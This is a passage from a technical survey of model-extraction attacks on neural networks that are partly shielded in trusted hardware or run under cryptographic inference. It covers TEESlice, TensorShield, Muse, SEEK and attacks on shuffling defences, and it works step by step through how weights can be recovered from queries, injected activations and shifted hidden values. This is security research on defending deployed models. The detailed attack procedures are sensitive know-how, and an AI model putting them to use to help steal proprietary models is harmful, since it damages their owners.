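TEESlice's ratio of 1.23 is slightly higher than that of full shielding, but this may not mean that it leaks. The attacker did better against TEESlice than against full shielding in eight combinations and worse in four. The replacements also had different architectures, because the attacker copied the design of the backbone and slices when attacking TEESlice. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding in the tests with 50 to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100.

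The owner has to train the model with this design from the start, and the model can lose some accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, which is more than the 1% limit should allow. On most of the other tasks the change was smaller, and some models improved.

Zhang and colleagues also tried TEESlice on BART, a language model, with three text tasks. Replacements averaged 55.5%, compared with 56.1% under full shielding and 81.5% with no shielding. Li and colleagues extended the approach to larger language models using LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The added matrices are natural candidates for slices.

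### Choosing which weights to hide

Owners who have already trained a model cannot use TEESlice without starting again. For them, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, try to find the few weights that matter most. They score each tensor, meaning one of the arrays of weights that make up a layer, with a product:

criticality = importance × (1 − similarity to the public model).

Importance measures how much the tensor's weights helped to reduce the training loss. Similarity compares heat maps of the parts of an image that the tensor responds to in the private and public models. Suppose one tensor has an importance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, while another has 0.3 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.24. The owner hides the second tensor first, even though the first matters more to the network, because an attacker already has something close to the first.

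The owner hides tensors in order of their scores until a simulated attack does at most one percentage point better than it would against full shielding. The simulation is essentially Zhang and colleagues' attack and is also limited to 1% of the training data.

Sun and colleagues tested four image classifiers on four datasets. Replacements for networks under TensorShield were on average 1.03 times as accurate as replacements for fully shielded networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield hid only about 8% of the weights. Hiding the last four layers, as DarkneTZ might, covered more than 85% of the weights and still failed to protect the model.

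This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that an owner has to hide nearly everything. That may be partly because they chose which layers to hide by position, by size or at random, while TensorShield is designed to hide the ones an attacker would find hardest to replace. If an attacker fills those layers with public weights, a few hundred labels may not be enough to repair the network.

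TensorShield chooses which tensors to shield by running an attack, then tests its protection with much the same attack. The 92% of weights it leaves exposed still carry information from the private data. An attacker with a larger budget, or one who trained on boundary activations instead of labels, might be able to use that information. TEESlice's protection depends less on the choice of attack because its exposed weights were not trained on private data.

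In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) partly shielded a small version of the language model LLaMA-2. They put the attention and feed-forward layers and any LoRA matrices in the TEE, and added small random changes to the model's outputs. After 1,000 queries, the replacement's text matched 56.4% of the oracle's tokens (word fragments). Its BLEU score, which measures overlapping phrases on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.12.

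These figures provide little evidence about the shielding, because the attacker in this test only queried the model and copied no weights from the device. Moving layers into a TEE does not change the answers such an attacker sees, and Nayan and colleagues found that the model's raw scores were nearly the same with and without the TEE. The random changes to the outputs must therefore have provided most of the protection they measured. To test the shielding, they would have had to give the attacker the exposed weights, as Zhang and colleagues did.

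## Why can an injected activation be worth more than a natural one?

Natural activations barely vary in some directions, so they reveal little about the weights that act on those directions. An attacker who wants the weights themselves can therefore gain a lot by injecting their own activations at the boundary. An attacker who only wants a copy that works on ordinary inputs usually gains less, because those weights have little effect on the output for such inputs.

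Injection also gives direct control over only the first hidden layer of the segment. Beyond that layer, the work grows quickly, as attacks on whole networks show.

### A linear layer takes d + 1 queries

The simplest shielded segment is one linear layer with d inputs, whose output the attacker can read exactly:

v = Wu + c.

Here W is the matrix of weights and c is the bias, a constant that the layer adds. If the attacker injects the zero vector, the output is c. If they inject a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the output is c plus the first column of W. Repeating this for each of the d positions reveals all of W in d + 1 queries.

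Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output, weights (3, 1) and a bias of 2. The zero vector gives 2, which is the bias. The input (1, 0) gives 5, and (0, 1) gives 3. Subtracting the bias from the last two outputs gives the weights.

Extra outputs don't require extra queries, because each query gives one equation for every output. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,656 parameters, but 513 queries are enough to solve for them, or about 0.002 queries per parameter. At SOTER's speed on VGG19, those queries would take 23 seconds.

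*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the same count, d + 1, for linear regression. Carlini and colleagues give d, which leaves out the bias. Any d + 1 activations will do, not only the vectors used above, as long as the attacker could not have predicted the answer to any one of them from the answers to the others. Natural activations meet this condition if they vary in every direction, and then d + 1 photographs work as well as d + 1 injected vectors.

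Convolutions can need even fewer queries because they apply the same weights at every position. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels has 577 unknowns for each output channel, including the bias. One activation with 56 × 56 positions supplies 3,136 equations, so a single photograph could be enough if its patches are varied.

Injection helps when natural activations do not vary in every direction. Suppose the two inputs in the example are always equal in natural activations. The attacker sees that (1, 1) gives 6 and (2, 2) gives 10, and works out that the bias is 2 and the weights add up to 4. They cannot tell whether the weights are (3, 1) or (0, 4) until they inject (1, 0), which gives 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

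However, both pairs of weights give the same output for every natural activation, so a thief who only wants the product to work does not need the injected query. If natural activations vary in only k directions, k + 1 natural activations are enough, which may be far fewer than d + 1.

### When the answers are noisy

Real outputs are rarely exact. A device may round its numbers to 16 or 8 bits, and the owner may add random noise. With noise, the attacker needs more than d + 1 queries, and some queries are more informative than others even when natural activations vary in every direction.

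Consider one output of the layer, leave out the bias and measure activations from their average. The attacker sends n activations, which form the rows of a matrix U, and gets the answers

y = Uw + e,

where w holds the weights and e holds independent random errors with variance σ². Least squares picks the weights that minimise the total squared difference from the answers:

ŵ = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀy.

Substituting for y shows that the estimate is wrong by (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀe, which has covariance σ²(UᵀU)⁻¹.

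Now rotate the coordinates so that natural activations are uncorrelated, with variance λᵢ along direction i. For a large number of natural queries, UᵀU is close to a diagonal matrix with entries nλᵢ. The expected squared error of weight i is therefore about

σ² / (nλᵢ).

A direction with a hundredth of the variance has a hundred times the error. But what matters for a working copy is the error in its output. On natural data, weight i's error gets multiplied by an activation with variance λᵢ, so the expected squared error of the output is

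Σ λᵢ · σ² / (nλᵢ) = dσ²/n.

The variances cancel. Natural queries teach the attacker little about a weak direction, but natural data rarely tests it either.

An attacker who injects can choose how much to vary the activation along each direction. Let pᵢ be the average squared value they inject along direction i, which engineers would call its power. The weight error becomes σ²/(npᵢ), and the error on natural data becomes

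(σ²/n) Σ λᵢ/pᵢ.

The table applies this to two directions with variances of 1 and 0.01. The first three rows use the same total power, 1.01, and all errors are in units of σ²/n.

| Queries | Power, strong and weak direction | Weight error, strong direction | Weight error, weak direction | Error on natural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Injected evenly | 0.505 and 0.505 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2 |
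| Injected in proportion to √λᵢ | 0.918 and 0.092 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 1.20 |
| Injected evenly, values ten times larger | 50.5 and 50.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Injecting evenly across directions cuts the weak weight's squared error by a factor of 50. With σ = 0.1 and 100 queries, the typical error in that weight falls from 0.1 to 0.014. The error on natural data does not change, because the gain is offset by lost accuracy in the direction that natural data uses most.

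The third row shows the best split of power for copying the layer's behaviour. There, moving a little power from one direction to another doesn't change the error, so λᵢ/pᵢ² must be the same for every direction. This makes pᵢ proportional to √λᵢ. In the example, the attacker needs 40% fewer queries than with natural activations to reach the same error on natural data.

The branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements in this way is called optimal experimental design. Statisticians call a design A-optimal if it minimises the total variance of the estimated weights, and I-optimal if it minimises the average variance of the predictions. With total power fixed, injecting it evenly is A-optimal and the √λᵢ rule is I-optimal.

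For any number of directions, the I-optimal design has an error on natural data of

(σ²/n) · (Σ√λᵢ)² / Σλᵢ.

This equals dσ²/n when all the variances are the same, so injection then gains nothing at equal power. It approaches σ²/n when one direction has nearly all the variance, so injection can save at most a factor of d at equal power.

Equal power makes the comparison fair, but the attacker can use more. Making every injected value ten times larger cuts both kinds of error by a factor of 100, as the last row shows, or gives the same errors with a hundredth of the queries. The number format limits this increase. A 16-bit floating-point number cannot exceed 65,504, and 8-bit formats often cover little more than the natural range. Many transformers also normalise an activation before using it, which cancels any increase in its overall size. If the noise comes from floating-point rounding,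 it grows along with the output. Injecting along the weak direction alone would still help in that case, because the strong direction's larger output would no longer obscure the weak direction's.

Injection can help much more when the attacker has the wrong photographs. Suppose the attacker's photographs have a variance of only 0.0001 in the weak direction, while those sent by the owner's customers have a variance of 0.01. Using the attacker's photographs then gives an error on the customers' photographs of 1 + 0.01/0.0001, or 101 in the table's units. Injection with its power split evenly across the directions gives an error of 2, with nearly the same total power and no photographs. The same problem made unsuitable pools perform so badly in the active learning experiments, and an attacker who can write to the boundary may be able to avoid it.

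The √λᵢ rule requires some suitable data, because the attacker has to know the variances. They can measure these without any queries by running photographs through their copy of the exposed front layers.

### How few directions natural activations use

The example's ratio of 100 to 1 is realistic for at least one language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance along the strongest and second-strongest directions at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small public model. The measurements used 65,705 activations from 88 articles.

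| Point in the network | Strongest direction | Second strongest | Strongest, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (the first step) | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% to 4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2% to 4.9% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8% to 4.9% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% to 4.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0% to 4.5% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9% to 4.1% |

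From layer 3 to layer 7, the strongest direction had 100 to 134 times the variance of the next strongest. Untrained copies of the model had no comparable imbalance, so it comes from training.

The formula for the I-optimal design gives a rough estimate of how much this imbalance could help an attacker. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, one of the 768 directions holds 92.7% of the variance, and the attacker gains least if the rest is spread evenly over the other 767. In that case, the error on natural data would be about 71σ²/n with I-optimal queries, compared with 768σ²/n with natural ones. An attacker copying a noisy linear layer could therefore save at least 91% of the queries at equal power.

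After the final normalisation, the same calculation guarantees a saving of only 4%, although the true figure could be higher. Pythia also normalises activations before each layer's main computations, so the full imbalance would not reach those computations in a real layer. Where the owner puts the boundary could matter a great deal.

Other work on language models finds that activations use few directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that covering 98% of the variance typically takes far fewer directions than the activations span. *Lillama* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on activations being closer than weights to low-rank, that is, to fitting into a few directions. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes the same pattern. A layer's weights can therefore act on many directions that its natural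 inputs hardly use.

Engineers take advantage of this when they compress a model. *Lillama* describes the standard approach, and *LRCC* (2026) uses a version of it. The engineer runs sample text through the model, collects the activations X that enter a layer, and looks for a simpler matrix W̃ that minimises

‖XW − XW̃‖.

This measures the error in the layer's outputs on natural activations. The compressed model can still work well even if W̃ is quite different from W in directions that X barely covers. A replacement of the same kind could be good enough for a thief.

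These measurements come from language models. The image classifiers that SOTER protects may have more or less uneven activations.

### Inventing queries when only labels come back

If the attacker can inject an activation but sees only the final label, a query shows only which side of a class boundary the activation falls on, instead of giving an equation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study this problem for whole models that the attacker can query with any input.

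They contrast query synthesis, in which the learner can make up any query, with choosing from existing samples, as in the attacks with a pool of photographs. They argue that query synthesis models extraction better, because an attacker doesn't have to send realistic inputs. Any algorithm that learns from invented queries is then also an extraction attack that needs the same number of queries.

Choosing queries can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, as a one-dimensional example shows. The oracle returns "no" below some threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it, and the attacker wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining interval needs ten queries, while one who gets labels for randomly drawn points needs on the order of 1,000.

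The attacker can also get most of this saving by choosing which existing samples to label. Given 1,000 unlabelled samples, they could sort them and run the same search with about ten labels. In d dimensions, with a permitted error of ε, random samples take roughly d/ε labels, while the best active methods take roughly d log(1/ε) whether they pick samples or invent them. But the result for picking samples assumes a well-behaved data distribution, and the pool must contain points close to the boundary, while invented queries avoid both conditions.

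Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested query synthesis on half-spaces, classifiers that label x by the sign of w · x. The largest had 64 inputs and came from a dataset of small digit images. They recovered the direction of w to within a distance of 0.0001 using 900 queries. They could not recover its length from labels, because doubling w changes no sign. If the oracle had returned the value of w · x, 64 queries would have been enough, so seeing only labels multiplied the number of queries by about 14. At SOTER's speed, the 900 queries would still take only 40 seconds.

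Random errors in the labels meant the attack needed more queries, but did not stop it. When the oracle flipped 40% of its answers, a different query-synthesis method needed 36,546 queries for the same precision. The attacker could also repeat each query and take the majority answer, but that is much less efficient. By a bound that Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove, repeating the 900 queries often enough for 98% confidence could take about two million queries. Repetition also fails if the owner makes the device return the same wrong answer each time.

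Another defence did defeat the query-synthesis methods. It replaced the fixed classifier with a family of similar, accurate ones and drew a new member for each query. These classifiers disagree mostly near the boundary, where the query-synthesis methods concentrate their queries. Ordinary learning from random queries still worked, so carefully chosen queries can be worse than random ones when the owner concentrates the noise where the attacker queries.

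Some classifiers convert each input x into a feature vector Φ(x) and then apply a linear rule. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that an attacker who plans queries to such a classifier as feature vectors must then find an input that produces each one, and that for some vectors no such input exists. In a partly shielded network, the exposed front layers F play the same role as Φ. An attacker who can only submit photographs faces the same problem, but one who can write to the boundary can send the vector itself without searching for an input.

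The theory does not predict how many queries a deep network needs. Sanyal and colleagues cite it to support the view that model stealing is inevitable, but they found their budget of eight million queries by experiment.

### Controlling the first hidden layer

A segment with a ReLU in the middle computes

v = A₂ ReLU(A₁u + b₁) + b₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Attackers learn almost nothing about a unit while it is off, because small changes to its inputs have no effect on the output. If a unit stays off for every photograph, natural queries cannot reveal its weights.

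Injected vectors can switch such a unit on. For a unit with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5, injecting (1, 1) gives a sum of 2, which turns the unit on, while injecting (−1, −1) gives −12, which turns it off. An attacker who knows roughly where each unit switches can hold some on and others off. As long as no unit changes state, the whole segment is linear, and the d + 1 argument applies to its overall effect.

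To separate the units, Carlini and colleagues look for critical points, the inputs at which exactly one unit is switching. Their attack on one hidden layer can be illustrated with the same unit, whose output the next layer multiplies by 2:

1. The attacker moves along a random line and measures the slope of the output at both ends. If the slopes differ, some unit switched in between. They keep halving the interval until they find the point, say (1, 0.5).
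2. They pick one point just on each side of the switch and measure the slope along each coordinate at both. All the other units have the same effect on both sides, so they cancel out of the difference. What remains is 2 × 3 = 6 for the first coordinate and 2 × 4 = 8 for the second, up to a common sign. The weights are therefore in the ratio 3 to 4.
3. The unit's sum is zero at the critical point, which gives the bias. With weights (3, 4), it is −(3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) = −5.
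4. They work out on which side the unit is on. One way is to find inputs that raise or lower only this unit's sum. Lowering it leaves the output unchanged, and raising it does not.

After repeating this for every unit, the attacker knows the hidden layer up to changes of scale, which the next layer can compensate for. Recovering the last layer is then an ordinary linear problem, and *Navigating the Deep* points out that the attacker can solve it using only the answers already collected.

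Carlini and colleagues assumed that the oracle returns a single number, but an attacker at the boundary may be able to read thousands. When one unit switches, each output's slopes change by a multiple of that unit's weights. If the weights are (3, 4) and the multipliers for three outputs are 2, −1 and 0.5, the attacker sees (6, 8), (−3, −4) and (1.5, 2), each with a different rounding error. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine these rows into one estimate without extra queries. Combining them improved accuracy most clearly in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit.

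### Why later layers are harder

An attacker cannot probe the second hidden layer in the same way, because its inputs are the outputs of the first. To change only one of these inputs, the attacker would need a change to u that leaves all the others fixed. Carlini and colleagues note that this is impossible in general when layers get wider through the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) write in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that an attacker can rarely change just one unit's sum in deeper layers.

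Carlini and colleagues move the network's input in many random directions, calculate how the layers they have already recovered respond, and solve a system of equations for the next unit's weights. This method runs into several problems as the number of layers grows.

On average, about half of the units in a layer are off for any given input. The attacker cannot see the weights that lead from those units, so they have to combine several critical points of the same target unit. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2, 5, 3). One critical point might give (1, 2, ?, 3) and another (?, 4, 10, 6). The second and fourth entries are in the ratio 2 to 3 both times, so the attacker concludes that both points belong to the same unit, halves the second set of weights and fills in the missing 5. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the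 same difficulty and need to combine points.

Units that are off also restrict later layers. If only two units in the first layer are on, small changes to the input can move the activations in each later layer in at most two independent directions. Three active units in the second layer then give the attacker three unknown weights but only two independent equations. In the fourth layer of one network in *Navigating the Deep*, Carlini and colleagues' original method solved for the weights at only about 6% of critical points. Combining partial solutions from pairs of points made at least 90% of the points usable.

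Small errors grow too. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. They needed extra steps to refine each layer before going on to the next. The attacker also sees bends from every layer at once and has to work out which belong to the layer under attack.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that inactive units cause much of the trouble. It compares ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, so no unit is ever fully inactive. On the largest artificial network, the attack recovered between 51 and 57 units in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, even though the attacker had privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and the oracle's parameters.

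*Navigating the Deep* reports an attack that took about 297 million queries on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of eight units each. At SOTER's speed, that many queries would take five months. The attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but for about a quarter of inputs the network relied on at least one weight the attack had not recovered. The second layer has only 64 weights, but finding their sizes took about 19 million queries. With 16 units per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

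By comparison, an attacker who could inject into each layer separately and read its output before the ReLU would need 857 queries for the whole network by the d + 1 argument. The first layer, with 784 inputs, takes 785 queries, and the other eight layers take nine each. This assumes exact answers, and no shielding design gives an attacker quite this much access. But SOTER hides runs of only one or two operators, which are much closer to single layers than to the whole network, although it also disguises the values that cross the boundary. Attacks on cryptographic inference, covered in the next section, exploit a similar ability to change values in the middle of a network.

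Some of what an attacker could learn by injecting at every layer wouldn't help them copy the network. In the same eight-layer network, the researchers identified 104 weights that never affected the output, even when input values could range from -1,000 to 1,000. Injecting directly into a hidden layer could reveal those weights, but a copy would work just as well without them.

Attackers can also extract deep networks from labels alone, at least when the networks are small. Ito and colleagues attacked digit and clothing classifiers that had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Their replacements agreed with the oracle on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random vectors, so this figure does not measure how well the replacements would classify real images.

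Much of Ito and colleagues' progress came from a more efficient way to tell on which side of a critical point a unit is active. Earlier work needed between 100 and 1,000 critical points per unit and had to follow the boundary between classes away from each one. Ito and colleagues compare the boundary's direction on the two sides, using about 50 points that the attacker has usually collected already. On a wider network with 128 units per layer, this method identified the correct side for 506 of 510 units.

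Ito and colleagues still assume a fully connected network with a known architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions for convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. They worked out the size and arrangement of the filters from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights, and identified the exact architecture of every network they tested.

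All these attacks depend on the sharp bend in a ReLU. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that they can extend to other functions made of straight pieces, but not to smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points. Many language models use smooth functions, so an attacker who injects activations into one would have to train a replacement on the outputs that come back.

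## How many queries were needed when attackers could set intermediate values?

The clearest measurements come from cryptographic inference, where a dishonest client can alter values between layers. Published attacks needed from a few thousand to more than 500 million queries. Most of that difference depends on whether the client can read a layer's whole output or only a final label.

These clients can access every layer of the network. Someone attacking a TEE can usually access only the input and output of a block of shielded layers, so the query counts only partly apply to TEEs.

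### Client and server take turns

In the cryptographic protocols that Muse and SEEK attack, the model stays on the company's server. The server computes each linear layer on the client's data using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data. The client and server then compute each ReLU together from their shares of each hidden value.

The security proofs for these protocols assume a semi-honest client, which follows the rules but may study everything it receives. A dishonest client can shift the hidden value by submitting a different share. Chen and Fan point out that the server can't detect this, because the encryption that protects the client's data also hides the change.

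Other protocols let the client see the intermediate values and compute the ReLUs unencrypted, which is much faster. To protect the weights, the server shuffles each layer's outputs before sending them. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) and *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both attack this defence.

| Attack | What the client sends | What the client reads | Closest level of access |
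|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | An input, plus shifts at any layer | The final scores | (e) |
| SEEK | An input, plus shifts at any layer | The final label | (e) |
| Kim and Lee | Activations of its choosing, to each layer | That layer's outputs, shuffled | (c) |
| Li and colleagues | An ordinary prompt | Every layer's activations, shuffled | (b) |

### Muse: cancelling the ReLUs

A network without ReLUs would be a chain of linear layers, which is easy to solve. In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra, Srinivasan and colleagues showed that a client can effectively remove the ReLUs. Suppose a hidden value is −3, which a ReLU would turn into zero. The client adds 100 to its share, so the ReLU receives 97 and passes it on unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its share of the result, and the next layer receives −3. The client never learns that the value was −3, but it knows the ReLU had no effect.

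A client can then solve the layers from the back. Adding 1 to one input of the last layer changes each class score by one weight, so comparing the scores with those from an unaltered query reveals one weight per class. In the layer before, changing one input alters all the outputs, but with ten classes the client gets only ten equations per query, so it can keep ten outputs active and push the others so far below zero that their ReLUs output zero. This takes about one query for every ten weights, which matches the 1/n queries per parameter that Chen and Fan list for Muse, where n is the number of classes.

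Srinivasan and colleagues report that the Muse attack needed between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on a whole model, by Carlini and colleagues. (The Muse slides put the lower figure at 24.) The range is probably due more to variation in the older attack's efficiency than in Muse's. Carlini and colleagues' networks returned a single number, so the Muse attack would need about one query per parameter. The older attack used 312 queries per parameter on the 210-parameter network but only about 24 on one with 25,120 parameters, which would account for both ends of the slides' range.

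Muse also recovers the weights exactly, and the number of queries it needs depends on the number of parameters, not on depth. The slides mention tests on networks 100 times deeper than before. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Fan's comparison, which lists a maximum of ten layers for Muse and four for Carlini and colleagues.

### SEEK: reading hidden values from labels

Unlike Muse, which needs the final scores, SEEK works when the client sees only a label. It adapts the safe-error attack on secure chips, in which the attacker causes a fault and checks whether the chip's answer changes. If it doesn't, the fault must have hit something that wasn't affecting the answer at that moment, which can reveal a secret.

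A label rarely changes when one hidden value does, so the client first has to make the label sensitive to small changes. It adjusts its shifts until two classes, say cat and dog, tie for the highest score. Adding a tiny amount to the cat score then gives the label "cat", and adding it to the dog score gives "dog". Another change somewhere in the network would almost certainly break the tie and alter one of these two results if it affected the scores. If both results stay the same, the client concludes that the change had no effect on the scores.

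The client can use this test to measure a hidden value just before a ReLU:

1. **If the value is negative,** the client adds a growing shift to it. With a hidden value of −3, adding 2 gives −1, the ReLU still returns zero and the tie holds. Adding 4 gives 1 and breaks the tie. By repeatedly halving the interval, the client finds that the tie breaks at 3, so the value is −3.
2. **If the value is positive,** the client subtracts a shift before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. With a hidden value of 3, subtracting 2 and adding 2 changes nothing. Subtracting 4 makes the ReLU return zero, and adding 4 back gives 4 instead of 3, which breaks the tie.

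To turn these measurements into weights, the client also needs to know the layer's inputs. It pushes every value in the previous layer far below zero, so that all the ReLUs there return zero, and then adds the inputs it wants. If all the inputs are zero, each output equals its bias. If one input is 10 and the rest are zero, each output is its bias plus ten times the weight connecting it to that input. If an output rises from 2 to 32, that weight is 3.

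At first, the client could only shift values it couldn't see. By using the ReLUs to erase those values, it can set a layer's input outright, much like an attacker at level (c). Reading each number in the output still takes dozens of queries.

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The average error was about 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. SEEK took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 536 million for all 11.7 million parameters. This is 67 times the eight million queries the best data-free methods made to train a replacement for a CIFAR-10 classifier from labels, and more than 2,600 times the 200,000 made with Stable Diffusion.

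Those replacements had similar accuracy to their oracles but different weights, and they copied a simpler classifier. SEEK recovers nearly exact weights, including details that no attack on a whole model could recover. For example, 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) give the same output, but SEEK can distinguish them because the client can measure the value just before the ReLU, which is 3x in one case and x in the other. Only the last layer remains partly unknown, since adding the same amount to every class score never changes the label.

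SEEK's errors don't build up with depth, because the client sets the input to each layer directly instead of calculating it from earlier layers. In Carlini and colleagues' attack, a small error in the first layer became a hundred times larger in the second. However, Chen and Fan found somewhat larger errors in weights near the end of the network. A shift there occasionally moves both tied scores by the same amount, so they stay tied when they should separate. Chen and Fan suggest repeating the measurement from a different tie.

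Attackers who saw scores instead of labels would need far fewer queries. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 inputs, so its 1,000 class scores contain at most 512 independent numbers per query. At that rate, Muse's approach would need at least 23,000 queries to recover all 11.7 million parameters, compared with 536 million for SEEK. This is a rough projection, because nobody has reported running Muse's attack on a network of that size.

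### Kim and Lee: probing shuffled layers

Kim and Lee's main target is SAFHIRE, a system designed to run faster than fully encrypted inference. Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. The client encrypts a layer's input and sends it to the server. The server computes the linear layer, shuffles the outputs and sends them back. The client then decrypts them and applies the ReLU. When the client returns the result as the next layer's input, the server undoes the shuffle.

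Biswas and colleagues consider a client who can send any activation to any layer. They acknowledge that without shuffling, such a client could recover a layer exactly with a zero vector and one probe per input, as in the d + 1 argument. They also show that shuffling the outputs alone does not hide the values of the weights.

Suppose a layer has two outputs with biases of 5 and 1, and weights of 2 and 3 on its first input. The client sends three probes, and the server shuffles each reply differently:

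| First input | True outputs | What the client might see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 1 | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 9, 7 | 7, 9 |

Each output rises by equal steps, so its middle value is halfway between the other two. The only sequence that fits starting from 5 is 5, 7, 9, so that output's weight is 2. The only one starting from 1 is 1, 4, 7, so that output's weight is 3. The client repeats this for every input and uses the biases to group the weights by output. It recovers the whole layer except for the order of its outputs, though repeated values may require extra probes.

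An attacker doesn't need to recover the original order of a layer's outputs. If the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next are rearranged in the same way, the network computes exactly the same function. This undercuts Biswas and colleagues' argument that the missing order still protects the model because a layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, far too many to guess.

In later layers, the server also rearranges the client's input as a further protection. A client who sends a 1 in the first position doesn't know which input will receive it, or whether the same input will receive it next time. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the client can learn only which weight values occur in the layer and how often each occurs.

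Kim and Lee showed that shuffled outputs reveal more than that. For a linear layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries were enough to recover exactly a "permutation-invariant layer summary", their term for facts about the layer that stay the same however the server orders the outputs. They recovered these summaries without error for every linear layer of a ResNet-20, using 5,712 queries in total.

The total is low because a convolution reuses its weights across the image, so d depends on the size of the filters, not the size of the image. Adding up d + 1 over the layers of a standard ResNet-20 gives about 5,700. Even if each query required a complete inference, 5,712 queries would take less than 22 hours at SAFHIRE's fastest reported time of 13.65 seconds per inference.

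A summary is not necessarily a complete set of weights. A simple example is the sorted list of outputs for each probe. Consider two layers with no biases:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the two outputs | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | (1, 4) and (2, 3) |
| Sorted outputs for input (1, 0) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Sorted outputs for input (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Sorted outputs for input (1, 1) | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

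The zero vector and the two single-input probes give the same lists for both layers, although the layers compute different functions. A probe that combines the inputs can distinguish the layers. The 5,712 queries therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the budgets for training a working replacement. Kim and Lee say the summaries can identify a model, show which other model it came from, and improve attacks that use the final scores.

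Biswas and colleagues had also claimed differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any reply should be almost as likely if the weights were slightly different. The guarantee relies on random noise that the encryption adds to each output, but Kim and Lee argue that the noise is too small. The network only works if the client can round each output to the right value. If the noise is always below 0.5, a reply of 7.3 can come from a true value of 7 but not from 8. The client can therefore round the noise away, which is why Kim and Lee's recovery had no errors.

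### Li and colleagues: one prompt, thousands of times

Li and colleagues attacked shuffled activations in two small language models without altering any values. The client followed the protocol and sent the same ordinary prompt thousands of times. Li and colleagues ruled out changing the activations because that would break the protocol's rules and make the attack trivial.

Repeating a prompt gives the client slightly different activations each time, because these protocols store numbers with limited precision and the step that rounds them after a multiplication randomly adds an error of about 0.000004 at the usual setting. Without this error, the activations would normally be identical and the client would learn nothing new from the repetition.

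Because these differences are small, the client can also undo the shuffling. Suppose one reply is (0.50, −1.20, 0.83) and the next is (0.8301, 0.5002, −1.1999). The client can match each number to the closest one in the other reply and put both replies in the same order. With thousands of numbers, it uses a standard algorithm to find the matching with the smallest total squared difference. At the usual precision, this correctly matched all but about two of the 2,048 numbers in Pythia-70m's widest activations.

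The client now has matching inputs and outputs for each linear layer, so it can solve for the weights. It recovers the rows and columns in an unknown order, but the order is consistent across layers, so the copied network still works. This is more than Kim and Lee's summaries provide.

In principle, the number of queries only needs to be about the size of the widest layer's input, because each query returns activations from every layer. But the activations were so similar that the equations were very sensitive to rounding errors, so Li and colleagues used 16 times as many queries, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Varied prompts would have made the equations easier to solve, but the client could not have matched their shuffled activations.

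Li and colleagues put the cost at less than one dollar, based on OpenAI's prices and a prompt that gets a one-word answer. Those prices are for ordinary inference, and cryptographic inference is much more expensive, so the number of queries is the more reliable figure.

The table shows how well the copies predicted text from Wikipedia, measured by perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Version of the model | GPT-2 | Pythia-70m |
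|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.11 | 31.81 |
| Recovered weights | 47.92 | 44.46 |
| Recovered weights after further training | 21.15 | 32.43 |

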